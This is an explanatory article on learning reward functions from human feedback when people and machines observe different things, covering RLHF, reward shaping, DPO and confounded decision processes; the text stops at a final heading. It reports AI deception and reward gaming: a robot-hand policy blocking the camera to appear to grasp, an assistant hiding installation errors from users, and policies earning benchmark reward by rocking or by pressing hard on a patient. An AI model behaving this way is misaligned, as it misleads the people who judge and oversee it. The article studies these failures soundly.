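# Learning reward functions from human feedback when human and machine observations differ

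## What reinforcement learning needs from people, and who sees what

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Developers usually write the rule that determines the reward, but they can also ask people to judge the program's behaviour and infer the rule from those judgements. Most methods for inferring the rule assume that the person and the program have the same information about what happened. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found a simple case where this assumption was false while training a program to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People judged its attempts on video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, the program learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp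 it. A later blog post, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, points out that the judges could see the scene from only one angle. The developers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

### Basic terms

The learner is the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is the environment. For a robot hand, the environment includes the hand's own motors and joints. At each moment the environment is in some state, which here consists of the position and speed of every finger joint and of the ball. The agent picks an action, such as a voltage for each motor, and the environment moves to a new state. An observation is the part of the state that a particular party receives. The judges saw a flat picture, while an agent might receive joint readings, a camera image or the entire state. A trajectory is a sequence of states, with or without the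 actions taken in them.

A reward is a number the agent receives after a step, and the reward function is the rule that sets it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot arm that receives +1 for each object it picks up and puts in place, with a small deduction at every step for jerky movement. The rewards along a trajectory add up to the return. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward is worth 0.9 times as much if it is one step away as it would be now, and 0.81 times as much if it is two steps away. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

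States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. An agent that lacks a relevant fact, such as how far away the ball is, has an observation, not a state.

### Why developers ask people for feedback

In their chapter, Sutton and Barto set out the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of some number. Even if that is right, somebody has to write the rule that produces the number, and small mistakes in the rule matter because the agent pursues nothing else. For example, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces as well as for winning might find ways to capture pieces and lose the game.

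For many everyday tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the robot-hand post, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The rule would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which readings mean the table is clean. But people can recognise a clean table at a glance, so the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's staff also spent two hours writing a backflip formula by hand, and by their own account the resulting backflip was a lot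 less elegant.

That is only one trick, reported by people promoting the method. More recent work suggests that the difficulty is general and persists when language models write the reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model drafts a reward function in code, trains a policy on it, and revises the draft based on the results. These drafts typically score far better on benchmarks than human-written ones, but the benchmark score also comes from a formula that somebody wrote. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the standard reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock on the spot, and these earned comparable reward on tasks meant to test walking and crawling.

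A more careful procedure can help people write the formula, but it doesn't remove the need for their feedback. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) guide non-experts from a task described in ordinary language to a list of measurable outcomes that matter. They still use people's preferences between trajectories to decide how much each outcome should count.

### Where the two views differ

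Feedback reflects what the person knew and believed when giving it. That can differ from the machine's information in three ways.

Sometimes the person knows something that the machine cannot observe. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of an injured hockey or soccer player who takes the injury into account when deciding whether to shoot. A coach who later studies recordings of the matches, or a program that learns from them, can observe the player's position on the field but not the injury. If injured players shoot less often, most of the recorded shots come from healthy players, and shooting appears more likely to succeed than it would be for the whole squad. The same problem could arise in hospitals. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a physician who chooses treatments partly by the patient's mood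 and wealth. The program meant to take over these decisions receives neither, for privacy reasons.

In other cases the machine has information that the person lacks. For example, a chatbot may read several web pages to answer a question, and the user may give the answer a thumbs-up without having seen those pages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) opens with this case and adds a starker one, in which an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no errors and assumes the installation succeeded will rate a hidden failure above a visible one. Training on such ratings can lead to what the paper calls deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better partly because people overestimate it.

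Robotics researchers have dealt with this difference for years. The simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used came with penalties for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Judges cannot see torque on video, so the researchers removed the penalties. This made the test of their method fair, but it also removed a penalty that the tasks' original designers had cared about. In the 2026 reward-design study, two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings followed the benchmark scores closely on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, which simulates robots caring for patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the task's reward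 even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The researchers attribute the low correlations to quantities that are hard to see, such as contact force. But there were only two raters, and a low correlation does not show whether the ratings or the benchmark scores were wrong. On HumanoidBench, a policy could earn a high score by rocking on the spot, so the raters may well have been more accurate than the benchmark.

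The person and the program can also have the same view of the scene while the person is wrong about how the environment behaves. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous. A program that assumes they understand the route will infer that they like long walks, and a better camera would not prevent this error.

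These differences can combine. The user who finds no error message has to guess what that means, and would guess differently if they knew how easily the assistant can hide errors.

### Observing an action and setting it

When the person knows more than the machine, records of the person's decisions can mislead. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024), imagine a clinic with two drugs. Its doctors give the better drug to the oldest fifth of their patients and the other drug to everyone else. Age also affects who recovers. The youngest 40% of patients would recover on the better drug. If the other drug were ten percentage points worse, the youngest 30% would recover on it.

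In the clinic's records, nobody who took the better drug recovered, because only the oldest patients took it and they would not have recovered on either drug. Of those who took the worse drug, 37.5% recovered. Anyone who knew the patients' ages could see why, but in the example privacy rules keep age out of the data, so a program that compares recovery rates will choose the worse drug. Even a million more records of the same kind would only make the estimated recovery rates more precise, and the program would still choose the worse drug.

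Age is an unobserved confounder in this clinic, meaning a variable missing from the learner's data that influences both the person's choice and the outcome. Both influences are necessary for confounding. If the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, age would still have determined who recovered, but the two groups would have been about equally old, so the comparison would have been fair.

Researchers who study cause and effect therefore distinguish between observing that somebody took an action and setting the action, whatever would otherwise have determined it. They write do(x) for setting an action to x. In the clinic, 40% of patients recover if everyone is given the better drug and 30% if everyone is given the worse one, which reverses the order in the records. Schulte and Poupart give a more familiar example. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who stay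 at home, but sending a healthy person to the doctor does not make that person ill.

An agent that tries out actions itself is setting them, so it largely avoids this problem. Schulte and Poupart argue that nothing hidden from such an agent can influence its exploratory choices, so no unobserved confounder can link those choices to the rewards that follow. The problem arises when an agent learns from the decisions of someone who had more information. Learning from others is safe if the learner can see everything relevant. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by learning from the games of human masters, and Go has no hidden information. Medicine has fewer safe options, because a hospital can rarely let a program give out drugs to see what happens, and its records seldom contain everything the doctors noticed.

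### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can show that a failure must follow from certain assumptions, however much feedback people give. Lang and colleagues assume, among other things, that a judge's choice between two trajectories depends, with some randomness, on the return the judge believes each one earned. From this they prove that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the judge is shown, standard training favours whichever policy looks best to the judge. They acknowledge that real people do not choose this way, and they expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. That expectation is reasonable, but the proof does not establish it. The proof also cannot show how often real judges and tasks resemble the model.

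In a simulation, researchers write the true reward function themselves, so they can measure exactly how far a trained policy falls short of it. They can also replace the human judge with a program. Christiano and colleagues compared human judges with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the program's feedback to just as efficient. On one task, a four-legged robot, people did better than the program, apparently because the researchers had asked them to favour a robot that was standing upright. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent that learned from people failed to get past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to watch. A programmed judge makes only the mistakes that its programmer builds in, and few programmers would have thought to include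 mistakes caused by confusing clips.

Experiments with people can find such mistakes and, with random assignment, trace them to a cause. Shaheen and colleagues asked 211 participants to help plan routes for a cartoon elf across maps full of holes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and the others that it was slippery, but gave everyone the same goal. Participants who had read the warning tended to favour routes that kept away from the edges, whether they were choosing between two routes, correcting one or placing obstacles to change the elf's plan. Random assignment makes a difference in temperament between the groups an unlikely explanation. The statistical analysis attributes part of the effect to changed beliefs about slipping, and another part to something that the questions about slipping did not capture. Most of the participants were undergraduates,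 the instructions were blunt, and nobody saw the elf carry out a planned route. The researchers also did not train an agent on the feedback to see how badly it would behave.

Reports from deployed systems can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused it. Lang and colleagues cite the system card for o1, OpenAI's 2024 model, as evidence that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. Judges who see less than the machine could produce such behaviour, but so could other parts of the training, and finding out would require training the model again with better-informed judges. The robot-hand post is only a developer's anecdote about a simulation, without any figures, but the developers did change what the judges could see, and they report that this dealt with the problem.

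## How human feedback shapes or replaces a reward function

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes four points at which developers can feed a person's judgements into a learning program: the reward function, the estimates of future reward, the policy, and the individual decision about what to do next. The choice matters when the person and the program observe different things, because a mistaken judgement may only slow learning if it enters at one point but may change the program's goal if it enters at another.

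### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Rewards are often rare. A program rewarded only when its bicycle reaches a destination may fall over for a very long time before it learns anything. Reward shaping adds a signal to the existing reward to speed up learning, but a careless choice of signal can change what the program learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

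Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper of that name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal beyond the last one. Each step along the row costs 1 point, the step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 97. If each forward step along the row also earns a bonus of 3, the direct route earns 106, but going forward one place, back one place and then on to the goal earns 107. Each further trip back and forth adds another point, so the agent earns the most by going back and forth forever and never reaching the goal.

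Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. They gave every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and added this amount to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A forward step still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward step now carries an extra penalty of 3. The straight ride earns 106 and the ride with one detour earns 104, the same 2-point difference as without shaping.

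The same thing happens in every environment, because the added terms cancel. Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards zero. If the task ends, the usual convention sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from that state changes by the same amount, so optimal policies stay optimal and nearly optimal ones stay nearly optimal. (The goal in Klassen's example has a potential of 9 instead of 0, which adds the same 9 points to every ride that gets there.) Ng, Harada and Russell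 also proved that, conversely, any added reward that lacks this form will change the optimal policy in some environment.

The person who supplies the potential only has to guess how promising each state is. Klassen describes a grid in which each move succeeds 80% of the time and loses 1 point, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. The ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, because the program could then choose well by looking one step ahead.

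Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such a potential works as a first guess at Q-values, the estimates many programs keep in a table of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a program that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. Experience gradually corrects a bad guess, but if the initial values are too low, a program may need time exponential in the number of states and actions before it first finds a goal.

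Potential-based shaping therefore works even when the person giving feedback sees poorly or misunderstands the task, since their mistakes slow learning but don't change the optimal policies. The same applies to potentials calculated from past records, even records distorted by unobserved confounders, as in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025). But the classical guarantee covers only a fixed potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that in current systems the feedback and the learner's own estimates both change during training, and that it is still unresolved how the signal's rate of change relates to the stability of learning.

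### Why ordinary praise is not a potential

The simplest way to use a trainer's praise is to turn it into a number and add it to the environment's reward. Najar and Chetouani write this as R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the reward from the human. The guarantee no longer holds, because praise seldom has the form of a potential. With a potential, no loop back to the starting state can earn a net bonus. A trainer who says "good" three times as a robot approaches a table would have to say "bad" three times, just as strongly, as it backs away, and keep the same balance along every other route. People are judging what the robot just did and do not balance their feedback this way. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports research in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones, the same pattern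 of reward that sent the bicycle round in circles.

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to solve this by having the program learn a potential from arbitrary advice while it learned the task. Because their potential depended on the action as well as the state, the amount left over after the cancellation also depended on the first action, so the program had to add it back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this amount was the potential's initial value, and that setting it to zero would remove the problem. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the leftover amount is actually the potential's current value. That value has usually moved away from zero, so bad advice could make the program settle on a worse policy. Adding a correction restored the guarantee, but in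 the experiments good advice then no longer sped up learning.

Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative pushes the program's choice of actions towards the advice early in training, without changing the reward, and gradually reduces the push to zero. In their tests, good advice sped up learning, and the program still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. The advice came from short formulas, such as one point for every move right or down in a grid whose goal was at the bottom right. Human trainers are less consistent than formulas, but a push that fades to zero should eventually stop mattering, whoever gave the advice.

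### Predicting the trainer's judgement

Often there is no reward to add feedback to, so the program must learn from the trainer's feedback alone. Some researchers have used this feedback directly as the reward. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, a trainer's button presses counted as +0.5 or −0.5 and silence counted as zero. The program learned useful behaviour when the trainer was consistent and did worse otherwise. But a program that maximizes its total praise over time has the same problem as the bicycle, because it can benefit from any loop that collects praise repeatedly.

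Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), from 2009, avoids this by not adding up praise. A trainer watches the agent and gives a score H(s, a) to some of its actions. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts these scores, by minimizing the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. In each new state, it takes the action with the highest predicted score.

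TAMER ignores later scores because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already considered an action's future effects when scoring it. Praise for a chess move, for example, already reflects the position it leads to, so adding the praise for later moves would count the same benefits twice. In Klassen's row of positions, a trainer might give 3 points for each forward step and none for each backward step. In each position, a TAMER agent would compare only the scores for the two actions, not the total a round trip would earn, so it would always go forward.

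The trainer has to observe the state and the action, and judge them by a standard that doesn't change with the agent's current behaviour. The program also has to observe whatever the trainer is responding to. Suppose a trainer praises a robot for driving fast on dry floors and criticises it for driving fast on wet ones, but the robot cannot detect water. The squared-error fit then predicts the average of the two judgements, weighted by how often each occurred in training. If most of the training floors were dry, the robot will drive fast on wet floors.

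Trainers don't need to be good at the task. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2018 Garrett Warnell and colleagues extended TAMER to a bowling video game, with the screen's pixels as input, and that the agents played better than their trainers.

### Praise relative to current behaviour

Trainers often stop praising an action once the learner does it reliably. Someone teaching a dog to sit will praise the first success enthusiastically and barely react to the hundredth. The hundredth sit is as good as the first, but the trainer's response depends on what the learner usually does.

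James MacGlashan and colleagues built a method around this in 2017 called COACH, or "convergent actor-critic by humans". They treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows its current policy from the start. Suppose a delivery robot usually takes a route worth 5 points and then tries one worth 7. The advantage of the new route, Q(s, a) − V(s), is about 2, and the trainer praises it. Once the robot takes the new route every time, its usual return is also 7, so the advantage is zero and the trainer is right to be silent. A TAMER program that counted this silence as a score of zero would average it with the earlier praise and lower its estimate of the route, even though the route is still worth 7.

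COACH is an actor-critic method, a type of algorithm that makes an action more probable when its estimated advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Such algorithms normally calculate the advantage from rewards, but COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage, and the trainer does not have to comment on every step. The trainer needs more information than in TAMER, however, because they must see the state and the action and also know how the agent usually behaves in that state. Someone who has watched only a few attempts may not know this.

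The two assumptions about praise lead to different learning rules. MacGlashan and colleagues used simulated feedback to show that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether the trainer gives the kind of feedback the designers assumed. Developers can partly control the kind of feedback they get through their instructions to trainers. For example, Thomas Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the program would treat their silence as approval and others that it would treat it as disapproval. This changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the program did well only if it interpreted silence accordingly.

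### Treating approval as evidence about an action

Policy shaping, which Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, leaves the environment's reward as it is and treats feedback as evidence about whether an action is right. A trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong". Let C be the trainer's reliability, meaning the probability that any one label is correct, and let d be the number of approvals of an action in a given state minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the action is right is then

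P = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand and the trainer's errors are independent. With m approvals and n disapprovals, the chance of getting those labels is Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ if the action is right and (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ if it is wrong. Each approval cancels one disapproval, so only the difference d = m − n matters. For a trainer with C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels they give.

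The program then multiplies this probability by the probability that it would have chosen the action based on its own experience, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose it would have turned left 30% of the time and right 70% of the time. If the trainer has given the left turn a probability of 0.94 and has not commented on the right turn, leaving it at 0.5, the program will now turn left about 45% of the time.

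This is a sensible way to handle careless errors, such as pressing the wrong button, but it is much less suitable for errors caused by the trainer's limited view. A trainer whose view of an obstacle is blocked will approve of the same collision course every time. After five approvals from a trainer with C = 0.8, the formula gives a probability of about 0.999 that the action is right, although the last four approvals added no information. No single value of C fixes this, since the same trainer may be almost always right in one place and almost always wrong in another.

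### Comparing whole trajectories

It can be hard to score single actions, especially for a robot with many joints, when the effect of one movement shows only later. In the 2017 backflip experiment people instead compared pairs of short clips. To learn a reward function from such choices, researchers need a model of how the return of each clip affects the person's choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two trajectories have returns G₁ and G₂, the probability that the person prefers the one with return G₁ is

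P = e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

This is a logistic function of the difference between the returns. When the returns are equal, the person picks each trajectory with a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives it 0.95. Under this model, people make mistakes, but fewer when the difference is large. Some versions multiply the difference by a number β that is higher for more reliable judges, much like C in policy shaping.

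The learner has no access to the returns, so it adjusts the parameters of a reward model until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the model. If a person chose clip A over clip B, training raises the predicted return of A relative to B, and raises it most when the model had given the opposite choice a high probability.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers apply this to language models. They usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Training has three stages:

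1. The developers fine-tune a language model on good responses that people have written. The result is called the reference policy.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference policy.

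In the last stage, the program maximizes the expected value of r(x, y), the learned reward for response y to prompt x, minus τ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. The divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses. If the policy moves far from those, it may find responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, such as very long or repetitive ones. The standard algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the policy changes in a single update.

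The method works as intended only if the judge sees everything that determines how good each response is. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date. The user prefers the second answer. A user who did not know who the president was could only have compared their style, and the reward model would have received the same kind of label.

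### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a 50% chance each and one of them has a reward that is 1 point higher. With τ = 1, the best policy produces the better response 73% of the time. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.5, it does so 88% of the time.

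The equation also works in reverse. Given a policy, one can calculate the reward for which that policy would be the best:

r(x, y) = τ log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would require summing a term for every possible response, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. The developers adjust the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which increases the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy.

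DPO is easier to run than PPO because the model does not have to generate new responses during training. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are somewhat wrong. They find DPO most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to represent people's preferences well. DPO and PPO rely on the same assumptions about the judge. If people preferred the wrong response because they could not see a problem with it, DPO will make that response more probable, just as PPO would.

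Developers have also begun to replace the human judge. Liu and colleagues describe systems in which another language model makes the comparisons. This is much cheaper than human feedback and has matched it on tasks such as summarizing text. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned from rewards based on such checks. An automatic check can give the learner information that a human reader would miss, such as whether code runs correctly. But it covers only what developers can test, and Liu and colleagues expect human feedback to remain necessary for qualities such as tone and helpfulness. Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers also study which ones to ask for.

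### What ideal comparisons can determine

Several reward functions can fit the same feedback equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how much of this uncertainty would remain with unlimited data. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same feedback, since no amount of that feedback can tell them apart. The remaining uncertainty is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result. For example, someone who only wants an optimal policy needs a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if its values differ.

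Under ideal conditions, comparisons give the learner enough information to identify the optimal policies. Suppose a person sees every trajectory in full, chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and compares every pair so many times that the learner knows each choice probability exactly. Each probability p corresponds to exactly one difference in return, log(p / (1 − p)). If the person prefers A to B 73% of the time, for example, A's return is about 1 point higher than B's. The learner can set one trajectory's return to zero and calculate all the others relative to it. Lang and colleagues restate this result by saying that the comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant. The constant changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

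The rewards for individual steps can still be uncertain. If a potential has the same value in every starting state, shaping with it shifts the return of every complete trajectory by the same constant, so comparisons of complete trajectories cannot distinguish the shaped reward from the original. This ambiguity doesn't matter for finding an optimal policy, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal.

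The argument depends on people making mistakes. A judge who always picked the better trajectory would reveal the order of the returns but not the distances between them. If such a judge ranks three outcomes as bad, middling and good, their returns could be 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. An agent choosing between the middling outcome and a coin toss between the other two needs to know which set of returns is correct. The coin toss has an expected return of 5, so it is the better choice if the middling outcome is worth 1 and the worse choice if it is worth 9. The Bradley–Terry model can be used to estimate these distances from how often people make mistakes, but only if mistakes become rarer with larger differences in return in the way its formula predicts.

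The calculation also works only if the person sees what happened. If the judges of the robot hand had preferred a disguised failure to an undisguised near miss 73% of the time, the learner would have scored the disguised failure 1 point higher.

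## Causal theory when the person knows more than the machine

The judges of the robot hand saw too little, but a person can also base decisions on facts the machine never observes, as the physician does when considering each patient's mood and wealth. In their 2022 paper, Zhang and Bareinboim ask whether a hospital could do without this physician once its program is trained. They assume that the program optimizes the right reward and has the exact average probability that each treatment will work. The program can still do much worse alone than with the physician's advice, even if the physician's own decisions are worse than guessing.

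### A decision process with a hidden variable

Zhang and Bareinboim add a variable Uₜ to each step t of a Markov decision process (MDP). They call the result an MDP with unobserved confounders (MDPUC), or a confounded MDP for short. The person and the machine both observe the state Sₜ, but only the person observes Uₜ. The person chooses the action Xₜ by a fixed rule that uses Sₜ and Uₜ, and a reward Yₜ follows.

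A causal diagram has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The diagram of a confounded MDP has these arrows:

- from the state Sₜ to the action Xₜ, the reward Yₜ and the next state Sₜ₊₁
- from the action Xₜ to the reward Yₜ and the next state Sₜ₊₁
- from the hidden variable Uₜ to the action Xₜ, the reward Yₜ and the next state Sₜ₊₁

No arrow connects Uₜ to Uₜ₊₁. The hidden variable takes a fresh value at every step, and earlier values give no clue to it.

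When a program replaces the person, it sets the action Xₜ without observing Uₜ, so there is no longer an arrow from Uₜ to Xₜ. The arrows from Uₜ to the reward and the next state remain.

### The physician's choices

In the example, a patient visits the hospital regularly. At each visit the physician measures the patient's level of corticosteroid, a hormone, which is either low (state 0) or high (state 1). The physician then gives a drug or withholds it, and the patient turns out healthy (a reward of 1) or not (0). Mood and wealth are the hidden variables. Each has two values, and all four combinations are equally common. For patients in state 0, the chances of health are:

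| Patient | Physician's choice | Health without the drug | Health with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood, wealthy | No drug | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Good mood, poor | Drug | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bad mood, wealthy | Drug | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bad mood, poor | No drug | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The physician picks the worse treatment every time, so patients have chances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.25 on average. If the hospital withheld the drug from everyone, the average would be (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.55. Giving the drug to everyone would also yield 0.55. Doing the opposite of what the physician wants would yield (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.85.

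The hospital's records contain none of these better outcomes. The patients who didn't get the drug were the wealthy ones in a good mood and the poor ones in a bad mood. Of these, 25% were healthy, the same share as among those who got the drug. Because of this confounding, a program that took the records at face value would estimate a 0.25 chance of health from either treatment, less than half the true figure of 0.55. State 1 has the same pattern with every average 0.1 lower: 0.15 for the physician, 0.45 for either treatment given to everyone, and 0.75 for the opposite of the physician's choice.

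If the program tried out treatments itself, it would correct its estimates to 0.55. But it still could not determine which patients need which treatment, and both treatments work equally well on average. The program can use its own information only to choose treatments that keep the patient in state 0 more often, and state 0 is worth only 0.1 more per visit.

Replacing people with a program can make outcomes worse even when the people are competent. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives an example in which outcomes are measured as harm avoided. People who respond to a hidden variable avoid 1.2 points of harm on average. Treating everyone would avoid only 1.0, but the treated cases in the records averaged 1.6 because people had mostly treated those who would benefit. A firm that relied on the records would expect to raise the average from 1.2 to 1.6 by replacing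 its staff with a program that treats everyone, but the average would fall to 1.0.

### An agent that asks before it acts

Zhang and Bareinboim propose that the machine should find out what the person is about to do and then make its own choice. They call this a counterfactual agent. It receives everything the autonomous agent receives, plus the person's intended action x′ at each step, and it chooses an action x that may differ from x′. To choose well for a single step, it compares the values of

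E[Yₓ | s, x′]

for the different actions x. This is the expected reward if the machine sets the action to x, in state s, given that the person was about to do x′. The quantity is counterfactual because x and x′ can conflict: it concerns what the drug would do for patients who were about to go without it.

In state 0, suppose the physician intends to withhold the drug. The patient must be either wealthy and in a good mood or poor and in a bad mood. The drug gives these patients chances of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85 on average, and withholding it gives 0.25. The agent gives the drug. It never learns the patient's mood or wealth, only which two of the four combinations are possible, and in this example that is enough to choose the best treatment for everyone. (A hospital that withheld mood and wealth for privacy might not be pleased that the physician's intentions reveal this much about them.)

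The best counterfactual agent can never do worse than the best agent that ignores the person, because it can disregard the intended action and follow any policy that agent could. It also can't do worse than the person, because it can always do what the person intended. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) gives the same two guarantees for what it calls a super-policy, and points out that the roles can be swapped, with a person making the final decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation.

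The guarantee compares the best policies of each kind. It does not cover an agent that has yet to learn what the person's intentions mean, and it does not account for the time the person spends. Zhang and Bareinboim also describe a hybrid agent that consults the person only some of the time.

Advice adds nothing if the person's decision depends only on things the machine also observes, meaning the diagram has no arrow from Uₜ to Xₜ. The machine could then predict the intended action from its own information. If the person also acts partly at random, the machine can reproduce that by randomizing in the same way. *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) stated this result and the guarantee for the confounded MDP. The 2022 paper proves both for a wider class of models in which hidden variables can persist.

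The converse is not true, although the 2022 paper comes close to claiming it when it calls advice "indispensable" wherever the arrow is present. Advice is useful only if it distinguishes between cases that call for different actions. If the drug were the better treatment for all four kinds of patient, the physician's choice would still reveal something about mood and wealth, but that information would not change a sensible agent's decision.

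### Adding the intention to the state

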